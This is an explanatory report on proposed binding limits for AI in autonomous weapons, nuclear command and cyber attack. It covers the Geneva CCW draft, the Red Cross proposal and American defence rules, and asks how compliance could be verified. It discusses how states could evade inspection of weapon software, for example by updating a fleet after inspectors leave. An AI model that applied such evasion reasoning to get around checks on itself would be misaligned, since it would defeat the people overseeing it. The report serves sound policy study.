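# Legally binding caps, bans and standards for AI in autonomous weapons, nuclear command and cyber attack: what each would require and how it could be verified

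## What a binding limit on military AI is, and what it means to verify one

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer drones, look for weaknesses in computer networks and, in some weapons, pick targets. Governments have debated for more than ten years, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva, whether autonomous weapons require new international law. Legislators and researchers have also drafted limits. Some of these limits would forbid weapons that attack people without a human decision. Others would keep a person in charge of any nuclear launch, ban AI-enabled cyber attacks on power grids, or restrict how capable an AI system may become.

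As of December 2026, no treaty specific to AI in weapons, nuclear command or cyber operations is in force. Existing measures are a mixture of domestic law, military policy, public promises and drafts, which are easy to confuse. A binding rule is an obligation in a treaty in force or in domestic law.

### Four kinds of instrument

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for making and interpreting treaties, requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and forbids them to use domestic law to justify breaking it. Under the convention, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States or Russia if they stayed out. A state that joins can still exempt itself from particular provisions by attaching a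 reservation, unless the treaty rules this out or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

The parties to a treaty can change it by agreement, and for the most part they also have to enforce it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a state suspecting a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can turn to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto action.

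A domestic statute binds the government and the people under its jurisdiction. The legislature can amend it, and courts and budget committees can enforce it, but a foreign rival can do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that some treaty provisions bind the United States internationally but cannot be enforced in American courts. Those provisions need a statute before the courts can enforce them.

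A military directive is an order from a defence ministry to its own forces. For example, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive binds the department, and superiors enforce it through the chain of command, but the department's leadership can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

A political declaration creates no legal obligations. At a 2023 summit in The Hague, the State Department issued one on military AI, a set of best practices that Potomac Officers Club's *New State Department Guidance Covers International Military AI Use* reported is not legally binding. The verbs in a text often show whether it is meant to bind. In a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States said it reserves words such as "shall" and "agree" for texts meant to create legal obligations, and that the president needs no approval from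 Congress to enter into non-binding ones. Each government can reinterpret or abandon its own promise, with political rather than legal consequences.

The choice between these forms is still open in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, failed to agree in November 2026 to negotiate a binding instrument. They gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

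Scharre and Lamberth find that whether an agreement is legally binding has had little or no bearing on whether arms control succeeds. States used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second despite treaties against both, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has held since 1985. In their account, governments hold back mostly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind.

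There is still one practical reason to want a treaty, which is to give inspectors legal protection. The United States told the Commission that privileges and immunities for personnel working in another state's territory generally require a binding text. Foreign inspectors in a weapons plant would want that protection, so a limit that depends on them probably needs a treaty, though one that states can check from a distance may not.

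### Caps, bans and standards

A cap limits an amount. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests a possible cap on the computing power that goes into military AI systems, provided that research first shows a firm link between computing power and risk.

A ban forbids a thing or a use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit developing or using any such weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

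A standard permits something if it meets stated conditions. The July 2026 version of the Geneva draft contained several standards. States would have to test autonomous weapons in realistic and variable conditions, and the functions that identify, select and engage targets would have to be adequately predictable and reliable. Most of the disagreement would then be about what counts as "adequately", such as how many wrong targets in a thousand is too many.

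Each kind of rule can attach to a different stage in the life of a weapon, and this choice decides what anyone checking must observe. Take a small armed drone that can choose its own targets:

- If states may not develop it, inspectors need access to laboratories, source code and test ranges, and must recognise a forbidden project before it has produced anything.
- If states may not possess it, inspectors can count drones in depots, though they must also establish which of them carry the forbidden software.
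- If states may own it but not deploy it, the evidence lies with units in the field: what they have, where, and in what mode.
- If only certain uses are unlawful, the evidence is a particular strike. Investigators must reconstruct what the operator knew and decided, perhaps from logs that only the attacker holds.

Governments tend to accept limits on use more readily because they give up less, but such limits have a discouraging record. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans with a simple focal point, such as "no gas", have mostly outlasted rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. States tried to restrict submarines and bombers to lawful targets, but those restrictions collapsed in wartime. Complicated limits have worked better in peacetime, between two parties, on things they could count. The American and Soviet missile treaties are the main example.

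### Verification and Nitze's test

Verification means collecting and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping its obligations. In *AI Verification*, a paper on how inspectors might check military systems for AI, Mittelsteadt (2021) warns that computer scientists use the same word to mean checking that a program behaves as expected. A program that behaves as expected can still violate a treaty.

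States have two main ways of gathering the information. National technical means are a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union used them to verify the SALT agreements and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, their Cold War limits on missiles and missile defences. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility or system that an agreement covers, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some treaties provide for neither. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, had no verification provision, perhaps because its drafters assumed that no state could build a battleship in secret.

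No verification method catches every violation, so the question is how much detection is enough. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, considered verification effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. By this test, verification can miss small or pointless cheating, but detecting and responding to a significant violation must together take less time than the violator needs to benefit from it.

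If a state needs three years to build enough extra missiles to matter, satellites spot the new silos after one year, and its rivals need another eighteen months to respond, the treaty passes the test with six months to spare. But if the treaty bans a targeting mode that an update can switch on overnight in ten thousand drones already in service, even thorough yearly inspections fail the test, because the state could switch the mode on between inspections.

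Mittelsteadt adds the more modest aim of discouraging violations. A government that cannot judge its chances of getting caught may hold back, so even a method that fails Nitze's test can reduce harm. That seems right for marginal violations, but it is less reassuring when a government expects a weapon to win it a war.

### Why software is harder to watch than missiles

Nuclear arms verification relies on physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Specialists developed a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted, and any trained expert could check the reading against an objective standard. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting in advance that an AI system will do harm.

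Limits on military AI are hard to verify partly because a weapon's appearance may not reveal whether it uses AI. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one; its sensors may be visible, but its algorithm is not. Access to the system's code is of limited help, because machine learning produces code that works but isn't readable. Mittelsteadt doubts that even very good engineers can decipher some of it, let alone visiting inspectors.

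Software is also easy to copy, so a state that deletes a program may have kept a copy elsewhere, whereas cutting up a missile in front of witnesses leaves it with one missile fewer. Software is also easy to change, which Scharre and Lamberth regard as the main weakness of inspections. If the permitted and forbidden versions differ only in code, the owner can quickly install the forbidden one across a whole fleet after the inspectors leave. They think continuous monitoring, or building the limit into hardware, might one day solve the problem.

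Dual use also makes limits on military AI hard to verify. The same image-recognition methods can find tumours or tanks, and private companies do much of the development. Fujimoto and Benz see a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties have failed for decades to agree on a formal verification regime. They blame the spread of research skills, the number of private and public actors, and the peaceful uses of most of the relevant technology. All of this applies to AI, and software is less tangible than biological equipment such as fermenters. States also have reason to keep their military systems secret, because opening them to prove compliance may show a rival where they are weak.

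Scharre and Lamberth accept most of this but reject the conclusion that AI is beyond control. They compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialisation" in the late nineteenth century. Governments of that period negotiated over particular products of industry, including submarines, exploding bullets and poison gas. They could define a submarine, and they did not need to stop civilians from using engines. Where the limits failed, it was because of how the weapons worked in war. By analogy, states could regulate a few dangerous uses of AI without restricting the technology itself.

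This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can define AI. It helps much less with verification, since compliance with a narrow rule about use is often the hardest kind to check from outside. States can sometimes avoid this problem by writing the rule about something visible. To prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, a treaty could prohibit all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War negotiators did much the same when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But such a rule also takes away weapons nobody objected to, which makes it harder to persuade the armed forces that own them to accept it.

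How quickly a state could break a limit also matters, though pessimists may overstate this risk. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace of AI research matters less than the pace at which militaries can absorb it into training and doctrine, which is slow. This delay gives the other side time to notice a violation if forces still have to learn to use the capability, but not if the function is already installed and merely switched off.

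### Nuclear command and cyber operations

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures, sensors and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Satellites and radars register a possible launch, officers judge whether the warning is real, advisers brief the leader, the leader decides, and coded messages carry any order to crews who check that it is authentic. AI could be used at each step. It could also shape the decision without making it, through decision-support software that analyses data or recommends actions to the person who formally decides. Fujimoto and Benz show why the human steps matter with an example from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected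 off clouds for missiles. Perry World House observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Such a commitment would also be hard to check, because an adversary probably cannot observe what software does inside another state's command system.

A cyber attack disrupts, damages or manipulates a system, while cyber espionage only collects information. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because both usually begin with the same break-in. An intruder in a power company's control network can copy its diagrams or open its circuit breakers, and engineers who find the intruder's code before anything has happened may be unable to tell which was planned. A ban on attacks alone would still allow spying, and therefore much of the preparation for an attack. The ambiguity is most dangerous in nuclear command,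 where a government might take a rival's eavesdropping as the start of an attempt to cut its leaders off from their forces. Any rule aimed at "AI-enabled" attacks faces another difficulty, because the damage alone may not show whether a person or a program chose the steps that led to it.

### The eight cases

| Rule | Legal status, December 2026 | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|
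| Geneva draft: ban some autonomous weapons, restrict the rest | Draft; experts have until 2028 to write a text, legal form undecided | Targeting software, test results, and records of who controlled particular strikes |
| American defence rules on autonomous weapons | Domestic only; the Pentagon can revise its directive and Congress its statutes | Internal reviews and approvals, which foreign inspectors have no right to see |
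| Inspection to show that software cannot fire a weapon | Research proposal | Code and wiring of the firing system, and the source of its commands |
| Human decision before any nuclear launch | No treaty; governments disavow machine launch without a formal commitment | Launch procedures and the links that carry the order |
| Safety standard for AI in nuclear warning and planning | Proposal | Test results, known failures, and how officers use the output |
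| Ban on AI-enabled cyber attacks on nuclear command and essential services | Proposal | Forensic evidence of the damage, the state responsible and the part AI played |
| Cap on the cyber skills of an AI system | Proposal | Test scores for every advanced model, unreleased ones included |
| Cap on the computing used to train AI | Proposal | Chips, data centres and records of training runs |

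## The Geneva draft: banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which its parties add protocols, each banning or restricting one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These elements are draft clauses that could end up in a binding protocol or in voluntary guidelines.

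The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, without objection from the United States, Russia or China. The report takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and allowing the others under conditions.

### The working definition

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technical parts, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target. The engagement must be lethal and happen without intervention by a human operator. The definition resembles the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

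Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how delegations had understood it. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by calling it defensive.

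In den Bosch also explained an exception to the definition, which applies when the people who plan or carry out an attack have themselves picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular enemy formation. If they have only named a class of targets, and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the definition still covers the system.

The phrase "operating together" may be the most troublesome part. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so the station is not part of the weapon. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari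 doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a distant computer may confirm it and the closest launcher may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new phrase might make any sensor that could supply data for such an attack part of an autonomous weapon.

A broad definition helps anyone writing rules, because states cannot escape it by splitting a weapon into parts. But it is a poor basis for inspection, because inspectors can count launchers but not combinations of parts that exist for only a few seconds.

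### What states would have to do

Most of the prohibitions restate international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed forces fight. IHL already forbids attacks that target civilians, fail to distinguish them from combatants, or are likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. The draft restricts autonomous weapons that cannot comply with this law. The July version also prohibited their use where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL", a clause the ICRC urged states to keep.

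Türkiye stated for the record that it reads "must" in these paragraphs as referring to obligations a state already has. If other governments read it the same way, the first tier adds no new prohibitions.

The prohibitions also apply late in a weapon's life. In den Bosch removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text does not mention design or development, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. A state could then build and stockpile a weapon that it may not lawfully fire, so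 the first evidence of a violation would be a strike.

For weapons that remain lawful, the draft relies on limits and human control. In den Bosch said that part of this section stayed close to the group's 2023 report, which asked states, when necessary, to limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. None of these limits is numerical, so ten minutes over one trench and twelve hours over a whole district could both be acceptable, depending on who else is there.

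Earlier versions had a stricter rule on targets, which limited autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. That rule was gone by July.

The draft also requires control and human judgement, so that armed forces comply with the law applicable in armed conflict. In den Bosch summarised it this way at a preparatory meeting in September, and the transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments disagree about how much the draft requires of an operator. Türkiye said the wording sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not call for constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. On these readings, an officer who confirms every shot and one who approves a six-hour mission in advance could both be exercising control.

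The draft also requires legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already obliges the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Türkiye and the United States are not parties. Türkiye's statement says each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations. Article 36 does not require states to publish the results.

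Other safeguards apply from testing through to use, but they are weaker in the September text than in the July one. Human Rights Watch notes that the text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to In den Bosch's summary, the remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon "can be understood". That will be harder to test, because engineers on a range can measure how often a drone picks the wrong vehicle but have no comparable measure of a commander's understanding.

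The remaining clauses cover responsibility and accountability, which each state would handle through its own institutions. In den Bosch cut one late paragraph to its essentials to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

The draft creates no inspectorate, no duty to declare weapons and no body to judge complaints, so it leaves each government to check its own compliance. Türkiye added that nobody should read the draft as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. An inspector would probably need some of that material to find out whether a weapon can select targets by itself. Negotiators will start from this text, but they could still add verification to a later protocol.

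### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC accepts the two tiers but wants more in each. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets and on the duration, area, scale and situation of use.

The ICRC supports the ban on autonomous weapons that target people partly because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing. The victims could be civilians or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law also protects. The ICRC is also concerned that police forces might then adopt the same weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals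 could acquire them.

The wording of the ban follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which defines such a mine as one that explodes through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". That treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and the Red Cross proposal similarly allows an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with four people inside. The ban depends on the target profile, the set of features the system searches for, so it covers a weapon whose profile describes a person with a rifle but not one whose profile describes a tank.

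The ICRC would also restore the restriction to military objectives by nature, such as warships, which do not become civilian objects between a weapon's release and its strike. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. The bus is a lawful target only while the army uses it, and a weapon released during that time may strike after the bus has returned to ordinary service.

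With these two additions, investigators could check whether a system's target profiles include people and whether it attacked an object outside an agreed list. Both are more definite tests than "compliance with IHL". Investigators would still need access to the software, or enough wreckage and records to reconstruct what the system was searching for. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

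### Four hard cases

Many warships carry guns that automatically detect, track and fire at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The draft's words about loss of life could cover these guns, because they apply to how a weapon is capable of engaging a target. Shooting down a missile kills nobody, but a gun that can hit a missile can also hit a crewed aircraft. In 2003 an American Patriot battery, a land-based air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members.

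The ship's gun therefore seems to fall within the definition, and it should satisfy the conditions easily. The Dutch peace organisation PAX explains in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the operators of older defensive systems are close to the weapon, can see what is changing around them and can switch it off. PAX adds that the targets, projectiles in the sky, are simple. The Red Cross rules would also allow the gun, since missiles are military by nature.

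A loitering munition is harder to classify. It is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If a commander sends one to attack any air-defence radar within a square 20 kilometres across, the definition applies, because the commander has named a class of target and the machine chooses within it. If the commander instead sends it against four radar vehicles that a scout photographed an hour ago, the vehicles look like a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch's explanation suggests that the exception then applies, even though the munition still chooses which of the four to hit.

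This fits badly with a definition based on capability, because the munition can carry out either order. It also makes the classification depend on the mission file. After a disputed strike, a government could say that its officers had chosen the group in advance, and outsiders would need the file to disprove that claim.

If the definition applies, duration and area matter. The longer the munition circles, the more outdated the commander's knowledge of who is in the square becomes. The Red Cross restriction would permit an attack on the radars but rule out a search for civilian lorries that the army may be using.

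The third system is a drone that finishes its attack after losing its link to the pilot. The pilot sees an armoured vehicle on a video feed and marks it. Jamming then cuts the link, but the drone's software keeps the vehicle in view and steers into it. A person has identified and selected the target, so the drone appears to fall outside the definition.

The answer changes if the software can search for a similar vehicle after the first one disappears behind trees, because the drone can then identify, select and engage a target without an operator, even if it has never done so. Türkiye reads the draft's clause on control as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised. Parameters such as "armoured vehicles north of the river" would leave many decisions to the machine. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack if the crew climbs out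 with raised hands.

From outside, the two versions of the drone look identical, and an update can turn one into the other.

The last case is software that proposes targets to an officer. It may combine drone video, intercepted calls and location data into a ranked list of targets, and the officer approves or rejects each one before another unit attacks. Israel has reportedly used such decision-support software in Gaza. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that the definition in the rolling text, the chair's working draft, would not cover it because the officer's approval counts as human intervention.

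The draft sets no minimum for that approval. The software stays outside the definition whether an officer spends half an hour checking a target or accepts one every twenty seconds, although the faster officer may be adding very little judgement. The September wording could blur the boundary further. If a setting allows the software to send its list directly to armed drones, the combination is arguably already "capable of" attacking without a person, even while an officer is still approving every entry. Governments that rely on such software will probably resist this reading, but without it the draft does not cover one of the main ways AI already influences who gets killed.

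### The November 2026 conference

The September report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, had circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. The mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A group of seven countries had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

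The conference kept the two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol, which leaves the legal form open until the drafting is done. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the decision a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The main governments had taken these positions:

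- The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Løvold reports that it also preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations.
- Russia said that IHL already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. It was willing to continue talks, but only within the CCW.
- China told the United Nations preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention, and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with five characteristics. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and another is that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would affect very little that armies want to buy.
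- Britain welcomed the report, called the CCW uniquely suited to the subject and asked for a next step with broad support. It did not ask for a treaty in that statement.
- France told the expert group that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to write one. It could live with the draft and thought that it contained the core of what was needed.
- Germany, together with France and five other European states, had proposed a two-tier approach in a 2022 working paper. It would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest.

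Support had appeared much stronger in a vote in New York three weeks earlier. Løvold reports that on 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported in the committee, had asked only for work to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots reported.

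Voting for the resolution did not commit the 163 states to supporting a treaty, because the text refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary, and General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. Jurist reported that by the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

### Whether existing law is enough

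Russia points out that IHL makes no exception for new technology. Using an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful, and a commander who releases one recklessly is already responsible. Russia also sees military and humanitarian advantages in these weapons. A system with good sensors might hit the right vehicle more often than a frightened young soldier would, and a ban adopted too early would prevent armies from finding out whether it does.

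Supporters of new law reply that the existing rules were not made with automated targeting in mind. The attacker has to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm is excessive. Someone who activates a weapon hours before it strikes cannot make these judgements for the moment of impact, because circumstances change. IHL requires attackers to take precautions, but it contains no agreed limit on how long or how widely a machine may search. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the ICRC told delegates in March that the text should go beyond restating the rules by clarifying how they apply to these weapons and adding specific measures.

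Austria's argument is more practical. It told the preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and the law will erode. The obvious reply is that vague common rules will not prevent this. Türkiye and Austria both accepted the September draft but plainly expect different things from it.

The claim that machines may become more careful than soldiers is worth taking seriously, because image recognition has improved quickly and could improve further. It weakens the ICRC's argument about battlefield mistakes, since a future system might reliably recognise a surrender. It does much less to weaken the argument about proliferation, because a reliable system for finding and killing people would be more useful to a repressive police force than an unreliable one.

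Existing law probably covers the worst uses, if someone can establish the facts afterwards. It does not give armed forces or their rivals a clear limit to monitor in advance. The September draft does not either, because so much of it restates existing law. Adopting it unchanged as a treaty would add little beyond some detail on human control. The more important disagreement is over the rules that the ICRC wants to add. A ban on machines that target people is close to the simple prohibitions that Scharre and Lamberth found have tended to last, whereas a duty to exercise appropriate judgement resembles the conditional rules that collapsed in wartime.

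### Consensus, or a treaty made elsewhere

Under the CCW's consensus practice, a single government can block a decision. Løvold notes that the convention's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. Consensus also weakens the texts that pass. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September text at the last minute. A state can also negotiate a weaker draft and still refuse to be bound by it. Türkiye joined the consensus while insisting that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

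In return, the governments most likely to build these weapons keep taking part in the talks. Russia has warned that discussions in another forum would be counterproductive. An agreement that Russia and the United States accepted would matter more than one they ignored.

States that want a treaty sooner could write one without them, either at a conference of willing governments or under a General Assembly mandate. Governments took the first route to ban anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted one to negotiate separately, and they finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. About 160 states now belong to the treaty.

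A similar process for autonomous weapons could produce a treaty that restores what the CCW draft lost by covering development, production and transfer, including the ban on targeting people, and applying to police forces as well as armies. It might also make manufacturers and allies of non-members more cautious. But a NATO country that joined would have to decide what its troops may do alongside American forces that use the banned weapons.

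The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have similar gaps. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the landmine treaty, which ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, linked to fear of Russia. The pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons would likely be stronger, since an army that expects heavy jamming may see no good substitute for autonomous drones.

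The landmine treaty is also easier to check, because witnesses can watch mines being destroyed but cannot confirm that an army has erased every copy of a targeting program. The treaty's members declare their stockpiles, destroy them within four years and report every year. If they doubt a member's word, they can send a fact-finding mission.

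## American defence law on autonomous weapons

The United States argued in Geneva against new treaty prohibitions, but the Pentagon has had its own written rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report on how it applies those rules, and in June 2026 a Senate committee voted to write much of the policy into law.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva draft does. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and time the shot.

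Designers of both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes Kelley Sayler, a congressional analyst, who explains that this phrase does not require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

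An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before forces use it in operations, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both rounds, as are some supervised defences, such as a warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an "urgent military need".

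In this report's terms, the directive is a standard rather than a ban. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the review. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

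On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required it to review the text every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. NSPM-11 also ordered the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written in a January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

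The directive is weaker than a statute because the department can change it without an act of Congress. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of a change, but lawmakers may learn that a rule has been dropped only afterwards. However, a statute that kept the directive's word "appropriate" and its waiver would mostly make a vague rule harder to remove.

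### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year. Lawmakers treat it as a bill that has to pass, so they attach policies to it that might fail as separate bills.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill in June. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but sets conditions. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and design and use the systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

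The more useful parts are the details, because the directive's main phrase has never had a clear definition. Under the committee's text:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack, with a fail-safe that restores manual control.
- The system must send its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's operational testing office must ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
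- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The text would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. One weakness is funding, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office by two-thirds.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits the provision on human responsibility to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. According to Arms Control Today, most of the language came from a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and large parts came from a bill that Kelly wrote with a House colleague. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provision into the base text of the defence bill. Kelly then voted against the defence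 bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the Iran war, but the committee advanced it by 18 votes to 9.

The amendment would stop the department from dropping the human-judgment standard, but it wouldn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can bear "ultimate responsibility" for a drone that chose its own target six hours after launch. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore seem to go too far when they report that the amendment would effectively override Trump's memorandum by preventing the department from removing people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the text also leaves unclear whether the directive's existing waiver would survive.

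The House version would require less. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with 90 days under the memorandum. The new policy would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. These procedures would help an investigator know whom to question, but the bill sets no minimum for what that person must have known or checked.

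The Senate failed on 14 July to open debate on its committee's version of the bill, with 50 votes for and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own bill on 22 July. Negotiators worked from the two texts, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber published its own version that day and that the two still differed.

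The U.S. House of Representatives' December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. The June provisions on human judgment and responsibility were proposals that negotiators could rewrite or drop. They are not binding unless both chambers pass them in the same text and the bill becomes law.

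### What Congress can find out

Even if Congress enacts a rule on human judgment, someone will still have to detect any violations by the department, and much of the evidence will be classified.

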